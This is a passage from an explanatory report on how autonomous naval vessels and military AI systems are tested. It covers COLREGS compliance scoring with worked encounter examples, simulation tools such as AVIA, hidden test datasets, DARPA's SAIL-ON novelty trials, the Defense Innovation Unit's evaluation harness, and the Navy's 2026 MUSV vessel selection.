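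*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that "safe distance" has no standard numerical definition. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (November 2026) lists interpreting the COLREGS and translating them into algorithms as continuing challenges.

### A crossing encounter

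Suppose the patrol boat is heading north at 10 knots. A cargo ship 3 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north is heading west, also at 10 knots. If neither changes course, they will collide in 18 minutes. The ship is on the boat's starboard side, so the boat has to give way.

The vessels start 4.24 miles apart. Because their speeds are equal, a 45-degree turn in either direction gives the same miss distance, assuming that the boat turns at once and the ship holds its course:

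4.24 × sin(45° ÷ 2) = 1.62 nautical miles.

A turn to starboard takes the boat behind the ship, while a turn to port takes it across the ship's bow, 1.76 miles ahead. The port turn also prolongs the encounter, because the vessels reach their closest point after 31 minutes instead of 13.

Miss distance alone is a bad measure of whether a boat has behaved correctly. A test that measured nothing else would score these two turns equally, and would score a 60-degree turn to port higher than either because it increases the distance to 2.12 miles. But the boat would still cross ahead of the ship, which Rule 15 requires it to avoid if circumstances allow.

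In *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms*, Porres, Azimi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 132 papers on ship navigation and found that 82 per cent defined safety by the distance or time to the closest point of approach.

### The MIT scoring method

Woerner and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a more complete scoring method with support from ONR and Battelle, a research organisation. They credit *A Method for Protocol-Based Collision Avoidance between Autonomous Marine Surface Craft* (Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues, 2006) with the first demonstration of COLREGS collision avoidance on the water. Several researchers had since claimed, without defining compliance, that their software complied with the rules. One algorithm correctly ruled out turns to port in head-on meetings but did not appear to favour turns large enough for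 the other vessel to notice.

The MIT method scores each encounter separately for safety and for following the rules. The safety score can combine distance with "pose", the directions the vessels are pointing at their closest approach. Pose depends on two angles. The relative bearing, β, is the direction of the other vessel measured from the boat's bow. The contact angle, α, is the direction of the boat measured from the other vessel's bow. If α is zero, the other vessel is pointing straight at the boat.

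For a chosen cutoff of 80 degrees, the score for α is

(1 − cos α) ÷ (1 − cos 80°),

where α is the size of the angle, whichever side it is on. Any angle of 80 degrees or more gets full marks. The formula for β is the same, and the pose score is the product of the two.

For the cargo ship, suppose testers give full marks for a miss distance of 2 miles and 60 per cent for 1 mile, and interpolate linearly between them. The last column shows the distance score multiplied by the pose score.

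| Patrol boat's turn | Miss distance | Distance score | Pose score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° to starboard | 1.62 miles | 85% | 75% | 63% |
| 45° to port | 1.62 miles | 85% | 9% | 8% |
| 60° to port | 2.12 miles | 100% | 4% | 4% |

The port turns score badly because the ship's bow points almost at the boat when they are closest. Testers can also average the distance and pose scores, which would give the 60-degree port turn 52 per cent. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, whether the boat passed would depend on the formula used.

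The score for following the rules starts at 100 per cent and loses marks for each fault. A give-way vessel loses marks for poor safety, crossing ahead, acting late or making a turn that is hard to notice. The deduction for delay is

*D* × (range at detection − range at manoeuvre) ÷ range at detection,

where *D* is the largest deduction the testers allow. If *D* is 40 per cent and the patrol boat waits nine minutes before turning, the range has halved and it loses 20 per cent. Its 45-degree turn would also now miss the ship by only 0.81 miles, which lowers its safety score.

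A stand-on vessel loses marks for changing course or speed. By default, a turn of under 2 degrees costs nothing, and the deduction then rises steadily to 50 percentage points at 30 degrees. In a head-on meeting, the pose part of the score is

((sin α − 1) ÷ 2)² × ((sin β − 1) ÷ 2)².

This gives full marks for passing exactly port to port and zero for passing starboard to starboard.

A vessel's score depends as much on the program's settings as on its formulas. Under the published defaults, a give-way vessel that turns 13 degrees without slowing down loses nothing for making an unclear manoeuvre, because the program drops penalties below 30 per cent. A vessel that turns 11 degrees loses about two-thirds of its marks. Mariners expect a turn of 30 degrees. Woerner and colleagues made every setting adjustable and left the pass mark to the certifying authority, so two test centres could use the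 same software and reach different verdicts.

The software can score vessels live or afterwards from their position logs. It assumes that an observer on shore knows exactly where every vessel is, which is reasonable on an instrumented range. Woerner and colleagues published no trial scores with the method.

Other researchers express the rules in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses this notation to calculate three scores for each nearby vessel, for collision avoidance, give-way duties and stand-on duties. Temporal logic makes the requirements exact, but someone still has to choose the distances and angles in them.

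### The Imazu problems

Testers also need encounters to which they can apply a scoring rule. The best-known set is the 22 Imazu problems, which specify the vessels' starting positions and headings. Cases 1 to 4 have one other ship, cases 5 to 11 have two, and cases 12 to 22 have three. *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024) used the problems to test a simulated high-speed hydrofoil and describes them as including worst-case encounters.

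In case 4 the other ship should give way, but in the hydrofoil simulation it did not act in time, so the hydrofoil had to avoid it. The case therefore tests a difficult part of Rule 17 with only two vessels.

Passing 22 randomly chosen encounters would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent, and passing these 22 is weaker evidence because developers can tune their software to them. The set is more useful for comparing how different algorithms handle the same situation. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) used it to compare three methods. One learned by trial and error, another treated obstacles as if they repelled the ship, and the third ruled out velocities that would lead to a collision.

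*Methods for Testing COLREGS Compliance in Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Molina, 2024), an MIT thesis that Benjamin co-supervised, draws its test cases from past collisions, navigational incidents and expert knowledge. Molina also designed them to be simple to run with real vessels. They should be more realistic than encounters with invented geometry, but they represent the mistakes of human crews, and software may fail in situations that people handle easily.

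Human results on the same encounters would provide a baseline. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a system that generates encounters for naval students and adjusts the difficulty to each student's score. The students identify the vessel that poses a risk and recommend an action. Testers could give the same encounters to the patrol boat's software and compare its decisions with the students', although this would not test how well the boat carries out a manoeuvre.

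### AVIA

Autonomy Validation, Introspection, and Assessment (AVIA) tests a vessel's decision software on many more encounters before the vessel goes to sea. It feeds the actual software simulated situations, which can include a dozen or more other vessels. The Georgia Tech Research Institute built AVIA with DARPA support for a programme to develop an uncrewed vessel that could follow submarines.

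In the first year, the team met its initial goal of running 1,000 one-hour scenarios in under 24 hours. The same tests would take one vessel 42 days at sea. More than 45 parameters can vary, including sea state, sensor capability and the number and type of other vessels.

AVIA chooses starting conditions by Latin hypercube sampling. For 1,000 tests, the method divides each parameter's range into 1,000 bands and uses each band once. This covers each range evenly, whereas purely random tests might leave gaps. The institute says it can cut testing time by a factor of ten. Unlike a covering array, Latin hypercube sampling does not guarantee that every pair of conditions appears together.

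Miles Thompson, an engineer on the project, estimated that perhaps a few thousand of the billions of possible combinations would cause problems. If 2,000 out of 2 billion did, 1,000 evenly spread tests would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. The team later made AVIA generate more scenarios around any problem it detected, although this would not help find isolated faults.

AVIA also records information at several points inside the software. If the vessel turns the wrong way, engineers can find out whether its sensors missed the other ship, its perception software miscalculated the ship's course, or its decision software selected the wrong response. The MIT scoring method uses position logs, which cannot distinguish these errors. Engineers could use the two methods together to find out which rule a vessel broke and where the error began.

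### How much testing the algorithms receive

Porres and colleagues found that most published algorithms had received very little testing. Their 132 papers came from 2010 to 2020.

| Testing | Papers |
|---|---|
| Simulation with between 1 and 12 scenarios | 86 |
| A real or model boat | 3 |
| None | 43 |

Only 48 per cent of the papers set out to comply with the COLREGS. A published algorithm with a few successful simulations is therefore weak evidence for a buyer. The figure covers academic research, so it does not show how thoroughly companies or the Navy test their vessels.

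*Risk-based implementation of COLREGS for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) tested a learned controller 100 times in each of three simple encounters. The controller behaved correctly every time. At best, these results rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent for each encounter. The developers warned that the behaviour might not carry over to more complex situations.

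Other learned controllers have had much worse results. In *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ships that could exchange messages failed to avoid each other in about 20 per cent of head-on encounters, 23 per cent of crossings and 17 per cent of overtakings. The 2021 study used different tasks and simulations, so the results do not show that its controller is better. No public ranking on the scale of VNN-COMP seems to compare different vessel software on the same encounters.

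Researchers have improved the tools since the 2021 review. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) argues that simulation requires so many runs that testers need automatic scoring. Porres and colleagues had already generated 6,000 scenarios to test one learned controller, using a neural network to pick the ones most likely to cause problems. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026) describes a similar search with three vessels, which looks for routes on which at least one of the other vessels collides with the ship under test.

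### Several vessels at once

The COLREGS assign duties mainly between pairs of vessels, and the duties can conflict. Suppose a ferry approaches the patrol boat from port while the cargo ship approaches from starboard. The boat must give way to the cargo ship but hold its course for the ferry. If it turns 45 degrees to starboard, it gives way correctly to the cargo ship but loses 50 percentage points for the ferry under the default MIT settings.

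The courts are more flexible and have ruled that a stand-on vessel may still make normal navigational manoeuvres, including a turn to meet its duty to another vessel. Woerner and colleagues therefore tell testers to compensate for such turns. To do this, the tester must know why the boat turned, which may not be obvious from its track when five or six vessels are nearby.

Most research avoids this problem. Porres and colleagues found that 82 per cent of papers involved only one other ship. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control* (2024) describes an earlier collision-avoidance method whose field experiments covered only two-vessel encounters. It also notes that some researchers have proposed alternatives for situations where following the COLREGS makes safety hard to guarantee. A benchmark for busy harbours would have to include such situations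 and specify in advance which departures from the rules are acceptable.

### Vessels that break the rules

The 2025 review reports an analysis of 513 collisions in which COLREGS violations were the largest contributing factor. An autonomous boat programmed to assume that all other vessels follow the rules is therefore unsafe, even if it follows them perfectly itself.

Suppose the two vessels in the crossing encounter swap places, so that the patrol boat is heading west and the cargo ship north. The ship should give way but does nothing. If the boat turns 45 degrees after nine minutes, they pass 0.81 nautical miles apart, but if it waits 15 minutes, the distance falls to 0.27 nautical miles, or about 500 metres. Turning immediately would give the largest distance, but the ship might be about to turn as well, and the boat must hold its course until it is apparent that the ship is not acting.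 The rules do not set a time or distance for this. Testers could vary when the ship reacts, including runs in which it never does, and record when the boat acts.

*The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) describes head-on tests on the water in which the other vessel deliberately broke the rules by holding its course and speed. In two of the experiments, the autonomous vessel avoided it, once by turning to port and once by turning to starboard. A collision count would treat both as successes, but under Rule 14 both vessels should have turned to starboard. Woerner and colleagues recommend failing a vessel that turns to port in a head-on encounter.

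Marine Link reports on British trials in which an uncrewed vessel had to deal with a give-way vessel that was not acting properly. Ralph Dodds of Atlas Elektronik UK, one of the developers, said the trials showed that the uncrewed vessel could make the necessary judgement. His statement establishes that the vessel coped at least once, but not how often it would.

### Military missions

Naval vessels have some exemptions from the COLREGS. In the Department of the Navy's *Certifications and Exemptions Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (2008), a Navy legal official determined that four uncrewed boats could not fully comply with certain provisions because of their special construction and purpose. Rule 1(e), which permits such exemptions, covers lights, shapes and sound signals and does not excuse a boat from giving way.

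Rule 18 gives priority to some military work. Power-driven vessels must normally keep clear of a vessel whose work restricts its ability to manoeuvre, such as one clearing mines, launching aircraft or transferring supplies under way. The rules do not list guarding a harbour as this kind of work. In US inland waters, even vessels that display the flashing lights for public safety work must follow the navigation rules and may not assume that an emergency gives them right of way.

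The patrol boat's job can conflict with these duties. To stop a suspicious craft approaching from starboard, the boat may have to cross ahead of it, which Rule 15 requires the boat to avoid if it can. A compliance benchmark would reward the boat for turning away and letting the craft through, while a mission benchmark might reward it for causing a collision. Testers therefore need to score safety, compliance and mission success separately, and commanders need to specify beforehand which departures from the rules they authorise.

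Predictable compliance can also help an enemy. If the boat always gives way to traffic on its starboard side, an intruder could approach from that side to push it out of position, then send a second craft through the gap. Fixed encounters with ships on straight courses would not reveal this weakness, so testers would need someone to drive the other craft and try to outmanoeuvre the boat.

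## Hidden test data and tests of response to novelty

Developers can tune a boat's software to any encounter they have seen, including the 22 Imazu problems. They can also tune learned components, which derive their rules from examples. A network that finds boats in camera images may score well on its training pictures because it has, in effect, memorised them, so testers use pictures its developers have never seen.

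Hidden test pictures usually resemble the training pictures, but a boat at war will meet things that do not. DARPA has funded tests of how AI systems respond when something in their environment suddenly changes.

### The four kinds of dataset

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of systems that use AI, though not yet generative AI or software that learns by trial and error. It distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

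| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Check the model's progress and tune the settings that control its learning | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measure what the trained model can and cannot do | Developers and testers, so that both evaluate it in the same way |
| Independent test | Measure how well the model is likely to perform in service | Testers only |

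"Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of defence testing. Developers use a validation dataset to adjust the model, and it does not show whether the system meets its users' needs.

Testers must see the developers' data to confirm that their own set shares no examples with it. The programme manager and the test organisations also set up a trusted agent, who helps them build the test datasets and keep the independent dataset hidden.

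Hidden test data can share no examples with the training data and still closely resemble them. Suppose the patrol boat's developers film the harbour for an afternoon and testers set aside every tenth frame. No frame appears in both sets, but each hidden frame shows the same ferry in the same light as the frames on either side of it. Film from another harbour in another month would be a much better test. The Department of Defense suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data include the combinations of features found in real operations. The second measure resembles NIST's method of finding untested pairs of conditions.

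The independent set must also include unfamiliar examples, because the boat will meet conditions its developers did not film. These might include snow, a new type of ferry or a lens smeared with salt. Testers can use synthetic images for things nobody has photographed, and should also allow for faulty inputs.

A single score can hide poor results on the unfamiliar examples. Suppose a network has to decide whether each of 1,000 images contains a boat. It gets 98 per cent of the 900 familiar images right and 50 per cent of the 100 unfamiliar ones, which is no better than guessing. Its overall score is still 93.2 per cent.

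According to the manual, the independent set should grow until it covers the operating conditions well enough to give statistically significant results, and test plans should define how to expand it. Adding new examples also restores some of the secrecy that a hidden set loses each time testers use it.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Suppose 20 companies offer the Navy a network for the patrol boat, and each network has a true accuracy of 90 per cent. All 20 sit the same 200-image test. They should get 180 images right on average, but luck raises some scores and lowers others. The standard deviation of each score is

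√(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 4.2 images,

or 2.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is typically almost two standard deviations above the average, so the best network should score about 94 per cent. It is no better than the other 19, and on 200 new images its expected score would be 90 per cent again.

This affects pass marks as well as rankings. If the pass mark is 93 per cent, each of these networks has a 9 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will pass is 86 per cent. A larger test reduces the problem. With 2,000 images, the best score should be only about 91 per cent. The effect is also smaller if the networks tend to fail on the same images.

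One company can benefit in the same way by submitting 20 versions of its network and keeping the best. If it learns the score each time, it can do better still by keeping changes that raise the score and dropping those that lower it. The network gradually adapts to the quirks of those 200 images, without the engineers needing to see them. The hidden set has then become another validation set, and the score rises while the network's performance at sea may stay the same.

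Testers can slow this down by limiting submissions or reporting only a pass or a fail, although engineers learn little from a bare "fail" about how to fix a fault. Testers can also keep a final test set that they use only once. These measures depend on the images staying secret, so developers have to bring their model to the testers instead of receiving the images.

NIST is building a platform that works this way. According to NIST (2026), organisations lend it unpublished datasets, and it tests developers' models on them. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests of 641 to 10,000 items. None is naval, and the closest to the patrol boat's work is recognising public safety events in images. NIST posts results for every submitted system, so a buyer can see how many competitors the top system had, but developers could also use the scores to guide their next submission. Hidden data do not solve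 the problem of generalising either, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

### How SAIL-ON introduced novelty

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, is probably the fullest attempt to benchmark open-ended behaviour. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA criticised researchers for testing their systems on novelties they had created themselves.

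DARPA therefore had ten teams build agents, which are AI programs that choose actions or classify what they perceive, and six other teams build the tests (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to open-world AI*). A firewall separated the two groups. Agents also had to work in more than one setting, so that developers could not build everything around the rules of one game. The settings included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and image recognition.

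DARPA defined a novelty as a situation that violates an assumption about agents, their environment or their interactions, even if nobody has stated the assumption. Whether something is novel therefore depends on the system. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent whose model of the world limits missiles to a range of 50 kilometres. A missile that flies 51 kilometres is novel to that agent but probably makes no difference to its mission.

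The programme sorted novelties into eight types. The chess examples below come from Holder and colleagues, and the others from Chadwick and colleagues, who imagined an AI-controlled fighter attacking an ammunition store defended by missile launchers.

| What changes | Chess | Air attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | There is a civilian town near the target |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | The missiles have a longer range |
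| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | The launchers can move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | A broken sensor sends no data |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the player a piece too | A damaged sensor sends false data |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | A launcher tries to destroy the fighter instead of defending the store |
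| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | An enemy fighter appears partway through |

A trial consisted of a series of games or other tasks. It began with the normal version, which the agent had already learned. At some point the testers introduced a change without telling the agent and kept it in place for the rest of the trial. They also ran a baseline agent, a leading program for the task with no special ability to handle novelty. Both agents usually got worse after the change, and the testers measured how far the agent being tested recovered. They reset that agent after each trial so that it could not carry over what it had learned.

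### How SAIL-ON scored detection and recovery

NRL helped design the scoring. Two of its researchers, Katarina Doctor and David Aha, co-wrote *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* with Pinto, Renz and colleagues. The paper explains why ordinary accuracy is misleading here. If a trial has 10 normal games followed by 90 changed ones, an agent that reports a change in every game is right 90 per cent of the time but has detected nothing.

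Under the programme's rules, a trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent raises its first alarm after the change, so an agent that always reports a change would score zero. Testers also recorded how many games passed before a correct alarm and the share of trials with a false alarm.

These measures have to be read together, because an agent can get a good detection score by luck. Suppose an agent ignores the game and has a 2.5 per cent chance of raising an alarm each time it plays. If the change comes after game 10 of 100, the agent will be credited with a correct detection in about 70 per cent of trials. If the change comes after game 50, the figure falls to 20 per cent. Trials with no change would show that it was guessing, because it would raise a false alarm in 92 per cent of them.

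Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report in *OpenMIND* that their agent used a partly random detector in the programme's Angry Birds tests. When they removed the detector, the agent raised fewer false alarms but also correctly detected fewer changes. They concluded that false alarms improved an agent's detection score when most trials contained a novelty.

Two ratios measured recovery:

reaction performance = agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it

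task improvement = agent's score after ÷ (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80 per cent of its games before the change and 30 per cent afterwards, while the new agent wins 60 per cent afterwards. The new agent's reaction performance is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, and its task improvement is 60 ÷ (60 + 30) = 0.67. A task improvement of 0.5 would mean it matched the baseline. If the new agent won 2 per cent of its games after the change and the baseline won 1 per cent, its task improvement would still be 0.67, but its reaction performance would be 2 ÷ 80 = 0.025.

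Testers also calculated the ratios for the first tenth of the games after the change, and task improvement for the last tenth of the games. A patrol boat that needs 50 encounters to adjust to a new tactic might have a good final score, but the intruders would have got through while it was adjusting.

### What the SAIL-ON evaluations found

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one agent's results from an independent Monopoly evaluation. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents, and a novelty appeared in one game and remained in the games that followed. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

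| Change | Agent: detected | Agent: games won | Best rival: detected | Best rival: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76 | – | 64 |
| New class of object, hard | 48 | 29 | 24 | 43 |
| Changed attribute, medium | 90 | 94 | 90 | 69 |
| Changed attribute, hard | 75 | 62 | 20 | 46 |
| Changed representation, hard | 32 | 82 | 20 | 68 |

The agent's ability to detect a change was a poor predictor of how well it played afterwards. It detected the hard new objects twice as often as its best rival, but won fewer games. It won 29 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected of a player equal to its three opponents. It detected only about a third of the hard changes in representation, but won more games than before.

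Some changes, which Pinto and colleagues call bonus novelties, make a game easier, so an agent's win rate can rise without the agent adapting. An easier game could partly explain the increase from 76 to 94 per cent, which is why the programme's ratios compare each agent with a baseline.

Holder and colleagues draw similar lessons from the whole programme. Some agents coped without adapting because their methods did not depend on whatever had changed. Agents that could describe a novelty did not adapt significantly better. Requiring a boat to explain what has changed before it acts may therefore not improve its response, although the explanation might still help its operators.

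Musliner and colleagues also had success with simple tactics, such as giving up on an action that keeps failing. In a Minecraft-like game, for example, an axe reduced the effort of cutting down trees, but making one took more effort than it could save. The right response was to use an axe if the agent already had one, but not to make one. To learn this, the agent needed only a record of how much effort each action took.

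Holder and colleagues report that humans still did better than the agents on the physical puzzles in *NovPhy* (2023), which one of the test-building teams based on an Angry Birds simulator.

Keeping the novelties secret also made the results hard for outside reviewers to check. Holder and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of a fair test. Testers could publish novelties once they had stopped using them, so that outsiders could check past results without spoiling future tests.

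### The Navy's test scenario

The Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific also worked with NRL and CUBRC, a research organisation, on a military setting for SAIL-ON. In its simplest scenario, the AI-controlled fighter could destroy the ammunition store and avoid the missiles as long as the missiles' range stayed the same. When the range increased, the agent did not detect the change and kept sending aircraft on the same mission, and the missiles kept destroying them.

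Chadwick and colleagues proposed three levels of difficulty, with average missile ranges of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres. They started with fixed ranges but planned to draw them at random, with standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 kilometres. An "easy" missile would then have a longer range than a "medium" one about 6 per cent of the time. Even without this overlap, range is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a longer range might not matter if the fighter already flies a wide detour.

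NRL researchers also worked on the general problem of measuring difficulty, in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). In 2025, Holder and colleagues still saw no clear way to tell how hard a task would be before agents tried it. Buyers therefore cannot assume that a "hard" test from one range is harder than a "medium" test from another.

The fighter scored 1 for destroying the target, 0.5 for aborting the mission and 0 for failing. An agent that always aborted would average 0.5, the same as one that destroyed the target half the time and lost an aircraft the other half, though a commander would not regard them as equally good. The scenario also recorded casualties, targets destroyed and whether the agent detected the novelty, which testers could use to tell the two agents apart.

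### The Defense Innovation Unit's evaluation harness

More recent work covers AI models in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended or adaptive uses. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies to propose government benchmarks and an evaluation harness, which is software that runs models through tests and records the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a partner in the project, called Mystic Depot.

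The harness should work with any AI system and serve many programmes, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). It could test both a model that summarises intelligence reports and one that identifies ships. It would not replace sea trials for the patrol boat, because it tests AI models and the workflows around them, not the boat's engine, hull or radar.

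Companies had to explain how they would identify the abilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks and decide what counts as a good score. ExecutiveGov reports that they would set baselines using open models. The harness also had to run on networks with no outside connection. Vendors could then submit their models without learning the classified test items.

The Unit wants to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Suppose officers identify 85 per cent of suspicious craft, the software identifies 92 per cent, and officers using the software identify 88 per cent. A test that compared only officers with and without the software would make it look useful. With all three results, testers can see that the officers are overruling some of the software's correct answers. They would need far more than 200 encounters to be confident that the difference of four percentage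 points between the software alone and officers using it was real.

The harness should also simulate repeatable network failures. For the patrol boat's software, testers could cut the radio link for 40 seconds just as an intruder turned towards the warship, and do the same to every competing product. At sea, one product might lose the link at a critical moment while another lost it in an empty channel. The harness would run automated attacks on the models too, including prompts designed to mislead them.

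The Unit asked for benchmarks that resist gaming and, as Peck reports in *Military Times*, give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". These aims can conflict, because reusing test items lets testers compare this year's models fairly with last year's but also gives developers more chances to tune their models to the test. Testers could keep the same few secret items in every round for comparison and replace the rest.

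Proposals were due on 24 March 2026. The Unit does not appear to have announced an award or published results since, so Mystic Depot is evidence of what the Pentagon wants from its benchmarks, but not yet of whether anyone can supply them.

### Designed novelty and the novelty of war

The main objection to all these tests is that novelty designed by a tester is not the same as the novelty that arises in war. A developer could have thought of any change that a tester did. Holder and colleagues concede much of this when they write that true open-world tasks are "those we have not yet considered".

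SAIL-ON's surprises were also more orderly than those in war. Agents knew that a trial would contain at most one change, and they had many games to adjust to it. Chadwick and colleagues describe several surprises in a single operation, NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian troops were better equipped than expected, air defences forced aircraft to fly higher, which made targets harder to find, and missile crews unexpectedly limited their radar emissions. The Serbian forces also had good reason to choose whatever caused NATO the most trouble, while a test generator does not select changes for that purpose.

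Supporters of designed novelty can reply that it still separates brittle systems from adaptable ones. An agent that keeps losing aircraft because missiles fly a few kilometres further is unlikely to cope with a clever enemy. Testers can find this out in a simulator before any crew depends on the system, without having to predict the next war.

This reply gives better grounds for rejecting systems than for accepting them. The Monopoly agent beat its best rival after most changes but did much worse after the hard new objects, so adaptability does not seem to carry over from one surprise to another. A patrol boat that coped with a new type of ferry and a broken sensor could still fail against an intruder that hid behind a tug. Stronger evidence would come from checking whether systems with high novelty scores also cope better with later surprises that nobody designed.

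Simulators sometimes produce surprises by accident. Musliner and colleagues could not always tell a novelty from a bug in the simulation. A bug complicates scoring, but it may be closer to real novelty than anything on the testers' list because nobody planned it.

Another approach is to give systems long, messy tasks in the real world and have people study what happens. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends this for AI models in general, because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade automatically. The drawback is a small sample. Five successful trials rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent, so such trials are useful mainly for what observers learn about how the system behaved.

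Testers can also add real surprises to the independent dataset after they happen. After 1999, for example, they could have added cases of missile crews keeping their radars switched off. This helps prevent new systems from repeating earlier failures, but each tactic enters the dataset only after an enemy has used it.

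## Competitions, sea trials and accidents

Tests in the physical world include unplanned problems, such as sun glare, a fouled propeller or a radio that cuts out. They are slow and expensive, so organisers can run only a few. The best-known early examples in US defence research were races.

### The DARPA Grand Challenges

In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 finalists finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about 7 miles. In October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile desert course for a prize of $2 million. Five completed it, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

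The improvement between the two years is good evidence of progress, because it involved almost every vehicle. Stanley's win is much weaker evidence that Stanley was reliable. By the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* bound, one successful run rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Even if each of the 23 vehicles had only a 1 in 5 chance of finishing, four or five would probably have finished and one of them would have won.

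The races also left out most of what makes driving difficult. DARPA gave the teams a list of route coordinates two hours before the start, and the vehicles did not face ordinary traffic. DARPA added traffic in its 2007 Urban Challenge, where six of 11 finalists finished. Two of those six had collided with each other at low speed, so finishing did not mean a vehicle had driven safely, even in a race with traffic rules.

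### Student contests on the water

ONR has supported three student contests that RoboNation, a US non-profit, organises. The tasks change from year to year, but these are typical.

| Contest | Vehicle | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RoboSub | Small underwater vehicle | Pass through a gate, drop markers into bins, fire small torpedoes through openings |
| RoboBoat | Small surface boat | Follow a channel between buoys, avoid obstacles, dock in the correct bay |
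| Maritime RobotX | Catamaran about five metres long | Find a gate by underwater sound, read a sequence of coloured lights, dock |

The vehicles must do the tasks without a human operator. Judges award points for the tasks and also for design reports and presentations, so a team whose boat docks half the time could beat one whose boat docks every time if its report is much better. This makes sense for a contest meant to train engineers, but a buyer would need separate scores for each task.

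Repeated attempts can also make a boat look better than it is. If a boat docks successfully on 30 per cent of its attempts, and the rules allow four attempts and count the best, it has a 76 per cent chance of full marks. The Navy would care about the 30 per cent, and to estimate it, organisers would have to record every attempt, including those a team abandoned.

Teams usually know the tasks well in advance, so they can tune their software to buoys of a particular shape and colour. Nobody on the course tries to deceive the boat. However, a contest tests the whole vehicle, including the batteries, seals and connectors that software benchmarks leave out, so a boat with the best planning software can still lose because water got into a cable.

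### Choosing vessels for the Navy's 2026 trials

The Navy ran a larger contest in 2026, with production contracts as the prize. In March it asked companies for a Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) that could carry up to 25 metric tons of payload for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in sea state four. *Prototype Warfare* (Richards) describes sea state four as moderate waves of up to roughly 8 feet. *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the vessel also had to operate by itself day and night, survive the much rougher sea state seven, and keep working with all radio transmissions switched off.

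The first stage was a pass-or-fail review of each company's vessel design, readiness to manufacture and plan for testing at sea. Seven of 25 companies passed and went on to the sea test, according to National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction*. The U.S. Navy (2026) named the seven on 29 May and promised $15 million to each company whose vessel completed the test.

Saildrone, one of the companies the Navy rejected, said its fleet had travelled more than 2.5 million nautical miles since 2012, according to Military Times' *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out* (2026). Those miles are useful evidence about Spectre, the vessel it proposed, only to the extent that Spectre shares equipment and software with the older boats. But the Navy rejected Spectre because of its paperwork, in which a summary sheet gave loaded displacements (the weight of the vessel with its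 cargo) above the stated maximum.

In late October, the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that this was unfair, because the Navy had let Sea Machines through with a similar discrepancy. The Vanguard USA's *Court orders Navy to reevaluate Saildrone MUSV bid* reports that the court gave the Navy 60 days to reevaluate Spectre. Until then, the Navy may not commit more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. A benchmark needs a fixed scoring rule, but the Navy applied its entry rule differently to two competitors.

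Another company, Blue Water Autonomy, lost its case. The Navy had expected companies to bring a surrogate, a stand-in for the vessel they planned to build, to the sea test. Blue Water offered a catamaran, but its production design has a single hull. The court accepted the Navy's view that the catamaran was not representative. A test on a surrogate can show that decision software recognises a ferry and chooses a sensible turn. It is weaker evidence that the production vessel would complete the turn in time, because hulls differ in how they turn, roll and stop.

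### What the vessels had to do

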